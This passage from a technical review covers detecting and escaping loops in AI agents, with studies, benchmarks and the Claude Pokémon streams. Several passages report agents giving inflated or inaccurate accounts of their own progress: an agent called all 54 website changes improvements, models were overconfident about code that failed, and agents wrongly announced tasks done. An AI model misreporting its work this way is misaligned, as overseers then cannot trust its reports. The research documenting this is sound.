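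For some failures, a direct check works better than a monitor. Dubey wrote checks that recalculated an agent's stated total from its tool results. They caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the healthy runs. Most of these failures were wrong answers rather than loops, and the checks only work on tasks where a program can recalculate the answer.

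### Why most alarms can be false

When few runs are stuck, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. As an illustration, suppose that 52 of 1,000 runs are stuck, close to the rate of infinite loops that Nanda and colleagues found at Meta. A detector catches 71% of stuck runs and flags 5% of healthy ones:

- Stuck runs flagged: 0.71 × 52 ≈ 37
- Healthy runs flagged: 0.05 × 948 ≈ 47

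Of the 84 flags, 47 are wrong, or 56%. The detector also misses 15 stuck runs. More generally, if a share p of runs is stuck and the detector catches a share d of them with a false-alarm rate of f, the share of correct flags is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 29% of runs were stuck, the same detector would be right about 85% of the time. A detector tested on a difficult benchmark can therefore be much less useful in everyday work, even if its error rates stay the same.

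It also matters whether the false-alarm rate applies to a whole run or to each step. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag about 39% of healthy 50-step runs at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In Li and colleagues' 60 coding runs, a repeated error was a plausible but misleading sign of failure. They reduced each failing output to its first error line, removed details such as numbers and file paths, and checked whether the same error appeared again. It did in 9 of the 10 failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. A detector that flagged every run with a repeated error would therefore have been wrong about 36 of the 45 runs it flagged, or 80%.

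The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the intervention. A short reminder does little harm to a healthy agent, but stopping the agent may throw away an hour of good work.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can read the run and judge whether the agent is stuck. Unlike a simple rule, it can consider what the actions mean, so it may recognise that an agent is only waiting for a job to finish, or that ten different edits all rest on the same mistaken idea. The main drawback is the cost of the extra model calls, which adds up quickly if the second model reviews every step.

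A judge isn't necessarily accurate either. Dubey initially assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. When he tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts from recorded runs, it caught 55% of failures with 5% false alarms. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, relatively cheap model, and a stronger one might do better.

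Because the two detectors made different mistakes, using both could catch more failures than either alone. Calling the judge only when another detector flags a possible failure reduces the number of judge calls, but the judge then can't catch failures the other detector misses. In Dubey's simulation, this arrangement used 6% as many judge calls as judging every step, but with the judge's measured accuracy, it kept only 43% of the detections.

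### Rules that call for a second check

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a judge reviews the 84 flags in the illustration, confirms 90% of the stuck runs and wrongly confirms 20% of the healthy ones. About 33 correct flags and 9 false ones would remain, so 79% would be correct. The 90% and 20% rates are assumptions, and the benefit would be smaller if the judge often made the same mistakes as the rule.

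George and colleagues obtained a similar improvement without a judge. They first looked for unusually frequent sequences of calls, then checked whether the outputs were also similar. The sequence rule alone was right in 30% of its flags and the similarity rule in 16%. Together they were right in 62% and still caught 86% of the bad cycles. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the same runs they used for these results, so the method might perform worse on new runs.

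*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, checks for stagnation before an action takes place. A rule compares the proposed action with recent ones by type, text and screen position. If the action would extend a repetitive pattern, a local language model assesses whether the run has stagnated.

TokenEconomizer checks coding agents in two stages. After every tool call, a rule checks for repeated errors, a high concentration of errors, or a run that has exceeded its project's turn budget. A judge receives a summary of the run only if the rule finds one of these. The summary includes the last 24 actions and counts of edits, tests and errors, but leaves out file contents and the task description. The judge's instructions favour letting the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

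If the judge finds the agent stuck with at least 70% confidence, the system sends the agent a message suggesting a different approach. If the pattern recurs and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the run ends. The judge reviews the agent at most once every five turns. Each time it finds the agent productive, the wait before the next review grows by five turns, up to 20.

The judge cannot prevent one kind of stop. The run ends at 2.5 times the turn budget if three conditions hold together:

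- The agent has edited one file at least four times or edited at least three files.
- At least six outputs contain errors.
- At least 20% of failing outputs repeat an earlier error.

In one Sphinx task, the agent made 11 edits to the same file over 18 turns without running a test. The judge was 72% confident that it was stuck. After receiving a message, the agent ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 in an ordinary run. One pair of runs can't show that the message caused the difference, since agents vary from run to run.

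Across 277 tasks, this part of TokenEconomizer, used alone, cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, after counting the cost of the judge. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. The projects averaged 46 tasks each. Per project, the system consulted the judge 11 to 13 times, redirected the agent four or five times and stopped one or two runs. The detector seems selective enough to save money, but the results don't measure how often its judgments were correct.

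### Loops between agents

Several agents can form a loop even when none of them repeats itself for long. *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System*, a developer forum post, describes a system with separate agents for adding and multiplying. When asked to multiply the last answer by 2, the system kept transferring the request, and the receiving agent kept asking for another transfer.

Two agents can pass a task back and forth indefinitely without triggering a per-agent step limit if each agent's step counter resets whenever it receives the task. Each hand-over takes one step, so neither counter exceeds 1. To catch this loop, the detector needs a single history and step limit for the task, covering both agents. It can then count hand-overs or look for alternation in that history.

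Total cost may not reveal a stuck agent quickly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the conversation lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, which could easily go unnoticed on a bill. The researchers later found that every few messages a user had prompted the agents to write more, so this was not a true infinite loop. A detector that restarts its count after every user message would still have had difficulty catching it.

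Hand-overs are also a normal part of some tasks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had two agents work on a puzzle together. On harder versions, they often kept making legal moves back and forth without reaching a solution. A detector that stored the puzzle's positions could detect this from repeated positions, but a count of the agents' messages would not distinguish it from useful cooperation.

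### Finding loops before a program runs

Developers can find some potential loops in an agent's code before anyone uses it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops" in Python programs written with eight common agent frameworks. It works in five steps:

1. Translate the code into a common format that records model calls, tool calls, loops, exits, limits and changes to the agent's history.
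2. Connect these elements in a graph, including connections that a framework creates behind the scenes, such as one agent handing a task to another.
3. Find cycles in the graph that can repeatedly trigger expensive calls or add to the history.
4. Discard cycles that a firm limit covers, such as a maximum number of turns.
5. Have a language model review the remaining candidates and remove likely false alarms.

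An exit condition is a firm limit only if the program can enforce it. "Continue until the model stops requesting tools" doesn't qualify, because the model might never stop. The limit also has to cover the whole cycle. If an agent may take 20 turns per attempt but an evaluator can send its work back any number of times, the total number of turns is unlimited.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public projects. The first four steps found 340 candidates, and the language model narrowed these to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common problems were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

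One confirmed case of an unlimited retry loop was in NVIDIA's AI virtual assistant. When the model returned an empty reply, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt made the history longer. In another project, LiteRAG, a planner kept calling the model for a new plan until the model returned one that the program could read and accept.

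The six false alarms all came from limits that were hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default setting. Hou and colleagues also reviewed the results of two other methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so there may be more that all three missed. The language-model review was also somewhat unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases in three repetitions on the same 340 candidates.

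These cases show that a loop could continue indefinitely, not that it ever has. IAL-Scan also doesn't predict whether an agent will make progress. A program with a firm limit of 300 steps would pass its check, even if the agent spent nearly all of them stuck.

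## Can an agent tell by itself that it is stuck?

An agent can sometimes tell that it is stuck. Recent models often notice that they are repeating themselves and try something else. They are worse at noticing that a long stretch of varied work has achieved nothing, or that all of it is based on a false belief. An agent that reviews its own run reads the same history and notes that led it astray, so it tends to repeat the mistake in the review. Agents seem to do better with a check from outside the run, a fresh context, or a record of past attempts that they did not interpret themselves. The evidence is best for the outside check.

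### Judging its own progress

After six weeks of field observation, Park and Choi ran a controlled experiment in which an agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how long the text was, and how many steps a visitor had to complete. The agent had no access to the simulator. After each change, an evaluator either kept the new version or restored the last accepted one.

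Park and Choi compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six cycles. The first relied on the agent's own report and kept any change the agent gave a reason for. The second was a stronger model that read the site's files, the latest change and its own past verdicts. It was told to reject changes by default. The third kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Signups averaged 33.3 at the start.

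| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes kept | Improvements kept | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial, all standard advice for signup pages, and signups fell to 91.

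The stronger model made mistakes in both directions because it had no evidence of how these visitors would respond. When Park and Choi gave it a task with five requirements that it could check in the files, it judged every change correctly. The agent's own reports on that task were still wrong in half of the cycles, even though the evidence was available.

An outside check can be very simple. In further runs, the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted its change, and final signups still averaged 110.

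This was a small pilot with one agent model, and its simulated visitors responded instantly and predictably, unlike real visitors. The comparison also favours the outside check, because the pilot used the same measure to make decisions and to score the results. The agent's own report was also easy to beat, since nobody asked the agent to review its work critically. An outside measure can also be wrong. The simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification, but the stronger model reasonably objected that this would only add unverified signups. A rule that keeps only changes with immediate gains would also reject a temporary setback that an agent may need to escape a local optimum.

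Even an agent that recognises it is stuck may not act on it. In the field deployment, the agent noticed that its outcomes were not improving, but its loop rewarded new analysis, so it analysed the stagnation. After an outside check on real outcomes replaced that rule, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes in its next cycles. This is only one case, so something else may have caused the switch.

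### Correcting mistakes without feedback

Earlier research had found a similar problem on simpler tasks. Park and Choi recount that Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models did not reason better when they corrected themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse. This is a concern for methods such as Reflexion, in which an agent writes down lessons from its failed attempts, because the lessons depend on the agent's judgment of what went wrong.

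Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains from self-correction even without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because the stronger models' errors are deeper. If so, when a strong agent gets stuck, its own review may well miss the cause.

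A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer and defined a blind spot:

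blind spot = 1 − p(own) / p(user)

Here p(own) is the model's success rate when the error is presented as its own, and p(user) is the rate when it is presented as the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were usually capable of correcting their own errors.

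This supports having a fresh context review a run, because the agent's mistakes then appear to be someone else's. But the benefit could be small in practice. Tsui planted the errors in the main test. When Tsui instead took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot, so an agent built on one may gain less from seeing its work presented as someone else's.

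### Doubt during a run

An agent that is making no progress might become less confident, and the harness could use this as a warning. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. At three points in each run, another agent built on the same model looked at the work so far and estimated the chance that the run would succeed.

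| Model | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Average estimate three quarters through | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 27% |

The estimates fell in all three models, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. With Claude, they fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Three quarters of the way through, a randomly chosen successful run had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed run 53% of the time for GPT, 64% for Gemini and 52% for Claude, where guessing would give 50%. A harness that stopped runs based on these estimates would have stopped many that went on to succeed.

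Once the code was complete, reviewers built on the same models were overconfident again, estimating the chance of success at 61% to 77% on average. Telling them to look for bugs first reduced the share of failing solutions that they rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more on failing solutions, but these differences were not statistically significant.

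These results also suggest that a fresh context is not enough if the reviewer still reads the agent's work and finds it plausible. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before work began than when reviewing a finished solution, although these differences were not significant either. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. They tested estimates of whether the code would work, not whether the agent was stuck. Such estimates might be more useful for detecting loops, because loops are easier to see in a run's history.

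### Claude in Mt. Moon

A well-known example of an agent misjudging its own situation is Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red, which David Hershey of Anthropic began livestreaming in early 2025. The harness gave Claude annotated screenshots, some values from the game's memory, and files for notes. A second copy of Claude, called the critic, helped it maintain the notes.

Mt. Moon is a small cave maze that the player must cross early in the game to reach Cerulean City. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a post by a viewer of the stream, reports that Claude took 78 hours to get through it on its second attempt at the game. On the third attempt, Claude lost a battle after 25 hours in the cave. The game sends a player who loses back to the last healing station they visited, which was in front of the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had come out on the far side.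 It recorded that it had cleared Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route through, and the critic then reinforced the mistake.

From then on, Claude treated the cave as a wrong turn. Whenever it wandered in, it deliberately let its whole team faint to return to the healing station and look for a nonexistent road to the city. It did this at least eight times in a row. Each time it woke up where it had planned to, so the plan seemed to be working. The location name didn't reveal the error, because the road on both sides of the mountain is called Route 4.

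Claude reached Cerulean City after about 69 hours in the area. A commenter on the post credits the critic, which helped to end the loop by correctly identifying it. Earlier in the same run, the critic had supported the false belief that caused the loop. It plausibly caught the loop but not the false belief because the repeated fainting was easy to see in the record of Claude's actions, while nothing in Claude's notes contradicted the claim that it had cleared the cave. The false belief may have delayed Claude by as much as 44 hours.

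Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nevertheless an improvement. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, Hershey said that it would act on a wrong guess for some number of hours, whereas earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever". But the second attempt ended after 35,000 actions because Claude never realised that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken.

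### How later Claude models did

The next four Claude models got no further in the story, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in late 2025. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) attributes much of the model's faster recovery from loops to its being better at noticing repetition in its context. Mt. Moon was now fairly simple, but later parts of the game were not, as the following table shows. A step here is one round of reasoning followed by one or more button presses.

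| Model | Notable delays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mt. Moon, 78 hours and about 69 hours | Did not finish |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Erika's Gym, about 8,000 steps; Silph Co., over 50,000; Pokémon Mansion, 112,000 | Stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, several months | Did not finish |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One puzzle in Victory Road, nearly a day | Finished in May 2026 |

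Opus 4.5 spent about four days circling Erika's Gym and trying to cut through its roof, when it needed to cut down a tree. It eventually gave up and did another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. Its failed attempts had probably dropped out of its context by then, so a fresh context may have helped, but it could also have been luck.

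False beliefs were harder to escape than simple repetition. In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed a key lying on the ground, but it was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks before it picked up the key for no obvious reason. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 Follow-Up* (2026) credits such successes mainly to persistence, because viewers often declared the run doomed before Claude stumbled on the solution.

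Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to finish the game on the stream. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) describes it as better than Opus 4.5 at noticing that an approach was failing and trying another. It did this even though Hershey had removed the critic from the harness. But the decisive improvement was probably in its vision, because it could recognise the switches in Victory Road that had stopped the two previous models.

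Because it left puzzles quickly, Opus 4.7 sometimes abandoned ones it could have solved and lost time travelling between unfinished ones. A later model, Claude Fable 5, completed a remake of the game using only screenshots.

Much of this evidence comes from people who watched the stream, and nobody counted the loops. The harness also changed between models. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in one step and save screenshots, so we can't attribute its whole advantage to better self-diagnosis. Still, the models went from spending days in Mt. Moon to finishing the game, and they probably couldn't have done that without getting better at leaving loops.

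### Records the agent did not interpret

Claude's notes mixed observations with conclusions. For example, "Cleared Mt. Moon" was a conclusion, and after writing it down, Claude used it to interpret everything that followed. A log of the places Claude had visited would not have included that claim.

Some harnesses for other models give the agent a record like this, a map that fills in as it explores. With such a map, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps. At about the same time, Opus 4.5 had used 48,854 steps on Pokémon Red, a shorter game, without finishing. The models, games and prompts differed, and a map also makes up for poor vision, so we don't know how much of the difference came from having a reliable record.

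Park and Choi recommend that agents keep append-only logs, in which they can add entries but never change or delete old ones. This rule would have prevented Claude from deleting its route through Mt. Moon, and Opus 4.6 from tidying its files in a way that destroyed a useful note on what the switches in Victory Road looked like. But Park and Choi have not tested the rule on its own, and it wouldn't stop an agent from adding a false conclusion or ignoring a true one. One viewer saw Claude record that it had thoroughly confirmed a wall had no passages, then try the wall again whenever it came back.

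The record can be short, since one-line notes worked almost as well as full records in Chen and colleagues' tests. A harness can write these notes automatically from the tool calls and their results, without the agent having to interpret them first.

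## Does telling the agent to think again, or handing it over, get it unstuck?

Telling a stuck agent to think again helps in some runs, though less often than the most striking recovery rates suggest. Handing control to a stronger model for a couple of steps has produced larger gains, but the best evidence comes from text games that the stronger model could nearly always win by itself.

### Lessons for the next attempt

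Many later methods build on *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent wrote itself a lesson after each failed attempt. In ALFWorld's household tasks, an attempt ended if the agent took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or if it used more than 30 actions. A language model then read the record of the attempt and wrote the lesson, a short account of what had gone wrong. The harness reset the house, added the lesson to the agent's context and let it try again. It kept only the last three lessons.

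The agent, which ran on GPT-3, completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A comparison agent that got the same resets but no lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower, so the lessons helped beyond the effect of extra attempts.

In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp from there, without success. In its lesson from the failure, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The search order wasn't really the problem, but the lesson also mentioned that the lamp was on desk 1, and that fact was enough. On the next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

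Lessons are less useful when the agent can't tell whether it has failed. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. When it reflected on its code without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. It solved 60% when it ran tests without reflecting, and 68% when it did both. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, the lessons didn't help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts.

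A reset undoes the agent's mistakes, removes the failed actions from its context and gives it a full budget of steps. An agent rescued in the middle of a run has to recover without these advantages. But a reset is often impossible outside a simulator.

### Reflection during a run

In *ReflexGrad*, Kadu and Krishnan (2025) tried to get the benefit of reflection without a reset. They call the same design DPR in *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*. A language model scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress. Every third step, the model makes a small change to the agent's written instructions based on what just happened. If five scores in a row fall below 4, the model instead looks for the underlying cause and writes a plan with one to three subgoals. The agent then follows the plan for five steps without changes, so that low scores from the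 old approach don't disrupt the new one.

With a limit of 15 steps in ALFWorld, combining occasional in-depth diagnosis with frequent small corrections raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 35.1% to 75.4% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 88.1%. The small corrections helped more on their own, adding 26 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for GPT-5, while diagnosis alone added only about 7 for either model. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the two separate gains.

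The method needs many model calls, roughly 100 per task with Qwen. Another method, ReflAct, reached 80.6% with the same model and about 10 calls, although it also gave the agent a worked example. That example may have supplied knowledge that reflection couldn't. Kadu and Krishnan examined 33 failures and found that in 21 the agent didn't know which appliance to use. The diagnosis would be right that the food wasn't getting hot but wouldn't include using the microwave.

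### An observer that gives advice

Advice can also come from a separate model that reads the run. Wink, a system that Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, has a language model check a coding agent's record at fixed intervals, every five steps in one of their tests. The model looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, which the harness inserts into the conversation as a reminder that the user doesn't see. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file is told to use the copy already in its history. The agent keeps working during the check, so it has sometimes recovered by the time the advice arrives.

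Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs with a single intervention. The rate was 94.3% for reasoning problems, which include loops. These rates are easy to misread.

One is selection, because the observer would often flag an agent again if it ignored the advice, which moved the run out of the single-intervention group. In the 5,360 runs with several interventions, the recovery rate was 79.1% overall and 73.8% for reasoning problems. Combining the groups gives about 85% and 80%.

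The definition of recovery is also fairly weak. A language model read the 15 steps after the intervention and judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. An agent can pass that test and still deliver a broken program. Finally, the recovery rates include agents that would have recovered without advice.

Two other tests at Meta had comparison groups. In one, the observer checked about 1,500 runs but sent advice in only half of them. It found a problem in 18.6% of its checks without advice and 15.1% with it, a reduction of about a fifth. In the other, Meta turned Wink on for half of its production traffic for 15 days:

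| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% |
| Times an engineer stepped in, per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3% (not statistically significant) |

These averages include the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the effect on sessions with problems was probably several times larger. The savings are worthwhile at Meta's scale, but none of these measures shows whether the agents completed more tasks correctly.

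Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the runs that did not recover. The agent had disregarded the advice in 37% of them and ended the task early in another 22%. The rest involved broken tools, difficult merge conflicts, or agents that misjudged their own state.

### How many would have recovered anyway?

Agents often correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed 1,202 errors by agents operating a computer and found that the agents recovered from 54.8% without help. In web tasks, they recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. Recovery typically took two steps. Many of these errors were presumably slips rather than loops, but an observer that steps in after every error will be credited with many recoveries that would have happened without it.

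The cleanest way to test advice is to copy a run at the moment of intervention, advise only one copy, and let both continue. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this at 200 points across four benchmarks. By the same criterion, 33.5% of the agents recovered without advice and 60.5% with it. The advised copy got a higher final score in 74 pairs, a lower one in 25, and the same score in 101. Advice therefore helps, but in this test it left most final scores no better.

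Ji and colleagues also tested their own version of Wink, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B:

| Benchmark | No intervention | Wink | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (average reward) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (share of checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (problems solved) | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (steps completed) | 42.0% | 37.0% | 73.6% |

Wink clearly helped in shopping but hurt performance on Mind2Web Replay, where the agent works through recorded web tasks. The drop on SWE-bench Lite amounts to one coding problem out of 50. These results show that frequent advice may not improve an agent's performance, but they aren't a fair test of Meta's system, which uses much stronger models.

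Sentry did better partly because it also makes the agent rewrite actions that the environment can't execute. For other problems, it stores lessons outside the agent's context and shows at most five, only when it detects a matching failure. It adds a lesson only after checking that the agent recovered. Even so, by its own checks, it resolved just 64.0% of the cases in which an agent was repeating itself or had stalled, and 34.0% of those in SWE-bench Lite. Invalid actions were far easier to fix, with 92.6% resolved.

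### When advice does harm

The same advice can help an agent in one situation and hurt it in another that looks similar. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a fixed rule warned a shopping agent whenever the page stopped changing. The warning got the agent out of a search loop, but in a later task it appeared while the agent was choosing product options, which also left the page unchanged. The agent left the page and lost its selections. When they removed Sentry's check on whether an intervention was needed, the average WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent earned with no help.

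*AgentTether* (2026) had similar trouble. Its interventions led the agent to complete a net ten more tasks in a banking benchmark, one more in retail and no more in airline bookings. In some tasks that went worse, frequent messages around a necessary action seem to have made the agent replan instead of carrying it out.

The wording of the advice matters too. Gumaan found that telling very small models not to repeat a call did not reduce repetition. The message has to name the call it forbids, which puts the same words back in the context.

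Small models may also be unable to turn advice into a different action. *CANDID* gave Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that operates a desktop computer, a written warning whenever it was in a loop. The model repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of the tasks still failed. In one case, the agent had repeatedly tried to turn on a switch, and the reflection only restated that it should turn on the switch.

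### A corrective message as part of a better harness

Messages of this kind usually come with other changes to the harness, which makes it hard to know what the message contributed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) added three things to a coding agent's harness. A fixed detector looked for patterns such as the same command failing in the same way, then told the agent to try something else. The harness also shortened old tool results as the context window filled up, and corrected or blocked a few predictable command mistakes.

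With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 72 of 169 problems with the changes, up from 43 without them. Three other models also improved. But most of the gain probably didn't come from the messages. The detector intervened in only 31 of the 169 runs, while the harness shortened old results in 140. The original harness also ended a run when the window was full, so the agent with the changes often had longer to work.

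When Lewis repeated the comparison with a window of 262,144 tokens, the agent solved 102 problems without the changes and 101 with them. If the corrective messages helped much by themselves, some benefit should have remained. Lewis did not test the detector separately and recommends doing so next.

### Barring the repeated action

A harness can prevent the agent from repeating an action instead of asking it to change course. After *CANDID* confirms a loop, it has the agent propose four actions from the same screen, using a higher sampling temperature for more variety. It discards any that match the loop, and the agent picks from the rest. One agent kept pressing Ctrl+V to paste a web address although the clipboard was empty. It also proposed typing the address, which got around the problem.

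The loop remedy raised Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 35.3% to 38.8%. Written warnings alone raised it to 37.0%. This comparison overstates the loop remedy's benefit, however, because *CANDID* also let this agent declare a task done only if all its proposals agreed. Without that rule, barring loops made more agents wrongly announce that they had finished. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 32.8% to 34.8% with the loop remedy but without the finishing rule.

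That gain nearly vanished when the detector reacted to two similar actions instead of three, probably because it interrupted useful repetition. In 84% of interventions, all four proposed alternatives were the same type of action, such as clicks in slightly different places. An agent that doesn't understand why its click failed may just click somewhere else.

### Handing over for two steps

A hand-over gives the choice to a different model. Yu and colleagues tested a system called LoopRoute, in which Jev, the fast decision model from the microwave example, does most of the work. A slower language model that can reason takes over briefly when Jev gets into a loop. Each step works as follows:

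1. The harness summarises the observed state as a key k. In ALFWorld, the key includes where the agent is, what it is holding, what it has found, and which actions are available.
2. Jev proposes an action a.
3. The harness looks up N(k, a), the number of times it has counted that action in that state. If N(k, a) is 0 or 1, Jev's action goes ahead.
4. If N(k, a) ≥ 2, the harness discards the proposal, which doesn't use up a step, and the language model chooses the next two actions.
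5. Jev takes over again, with the language model's actions and their results in its history. Another loop triggers another hand-over.

In the microwave task, Jev proposed examining the closed microwave again at step 27. LoopRoute intercepted the proposal, and the language model opened the door instead, then took out the uncooled tomato at step 28. Jev then resumed control and completed the task at step 34, instead of running out of steps at 100.

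The language model first opened the same door that Jev had opened three steps earlier, and found the same tomato. This counts as a repeat under the formal definition of a loop. The next action got the agent unstuck, and it made sense only if the model had worked out that the tomato still needed cooling.

Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on ALFWorld and two text games, one about finding and fetching things (MapReader) and one about cooking, with seven language models as the helper. On average, Jev's success rate rose from 77.6% to 98.6% in ALFWorld, from 39.0% to 99.1% in MapReader, and from 54.0% to 84.1% in cooking. Compared with having the language model choose every action, handing over cut average costs by 31% to 71%, depending on the game, with almost the same success rate in ALFWorld and MapReader.

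### Why blocking repeats isn't enough

Yu and colleagues also tried two ways to stop the repetition without a helper. In one, the harness replaced a repeated proposal with Jev's next-ranked action. In the other, it removed the repeated action from the list and queried Jev again. The table compares both with handing over to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Setup | ALFWorld success | MapReader success | Cooking success |
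|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, next-ranked action | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, asked again | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev with hand-over to DeepSeek | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek alone | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

The MapReader results show especially clearly that an agent can stop repeating itself and still fail. Across 100 tasks, Jev alone made 5,462 repeats, counting each time it took an action for at least the third time in the same state. The two blocking methods cut this to 42 and 37, yet each succeeded in only 62% of tasks. Handing over to DeepSeek left 282 repeats but succeeded in 97%.

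Blocking raised success from 39% to 62%. But 38 tasks still failed, with only about 40 repeats across all 100 tasks. Even if every repeat had occurred in a failed run, that would average about one per failure, so these agents were no longer looping but still weren't reaching the goal.

A loop shows that one action isn't working but gives very little information about which other action would. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions and only one helps. Ruling out a useless one raises the chance that a random pick is right from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19. Jev's choices are better than random, but its second choice comes from the same understanding of the task that produced the useless first one. If that understanding is wrong about what remains to be done, blocking the first choice may just lead Jev to try other actions aimlessly. Chen and colleagues' blocker had the same problem. It removed nearly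 all executed loops but didn't raise Qwen3-8B's success rate.

### Better timing or just a better model?

The table also suggests that the hand-overs may have worked simply because DeepSeek could complete 98% of the MapReader tasks by itself. If so, any help from it might have worked, whether or not Jev was in a loop.

To test this, Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version that called the helper at random moments, using GLM-5.3 for both. They adjusted the random version until the helper took about the same number of actions in both. In MapReader, LoopRoute succeeded in 99% of tasks, compared with 74% for the random version. In cooking, the rates were 86% and 75%. In ALFWorld, the gap was only a few percentage points, and the amounts of help didn't match closely.

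In MapReader, random help did much better than the 39% Jev managed alone, so the helper's ability explains a good part of the gain. The same amount of help worked better when it came after a loop, but timing may not be the only reason, because the random helper took one action at a time and LoopRoute's could take two in a row. A second action can matter a lot. In the microwave task, a helper that only opened the door would have left Jev looking at the tomato again.

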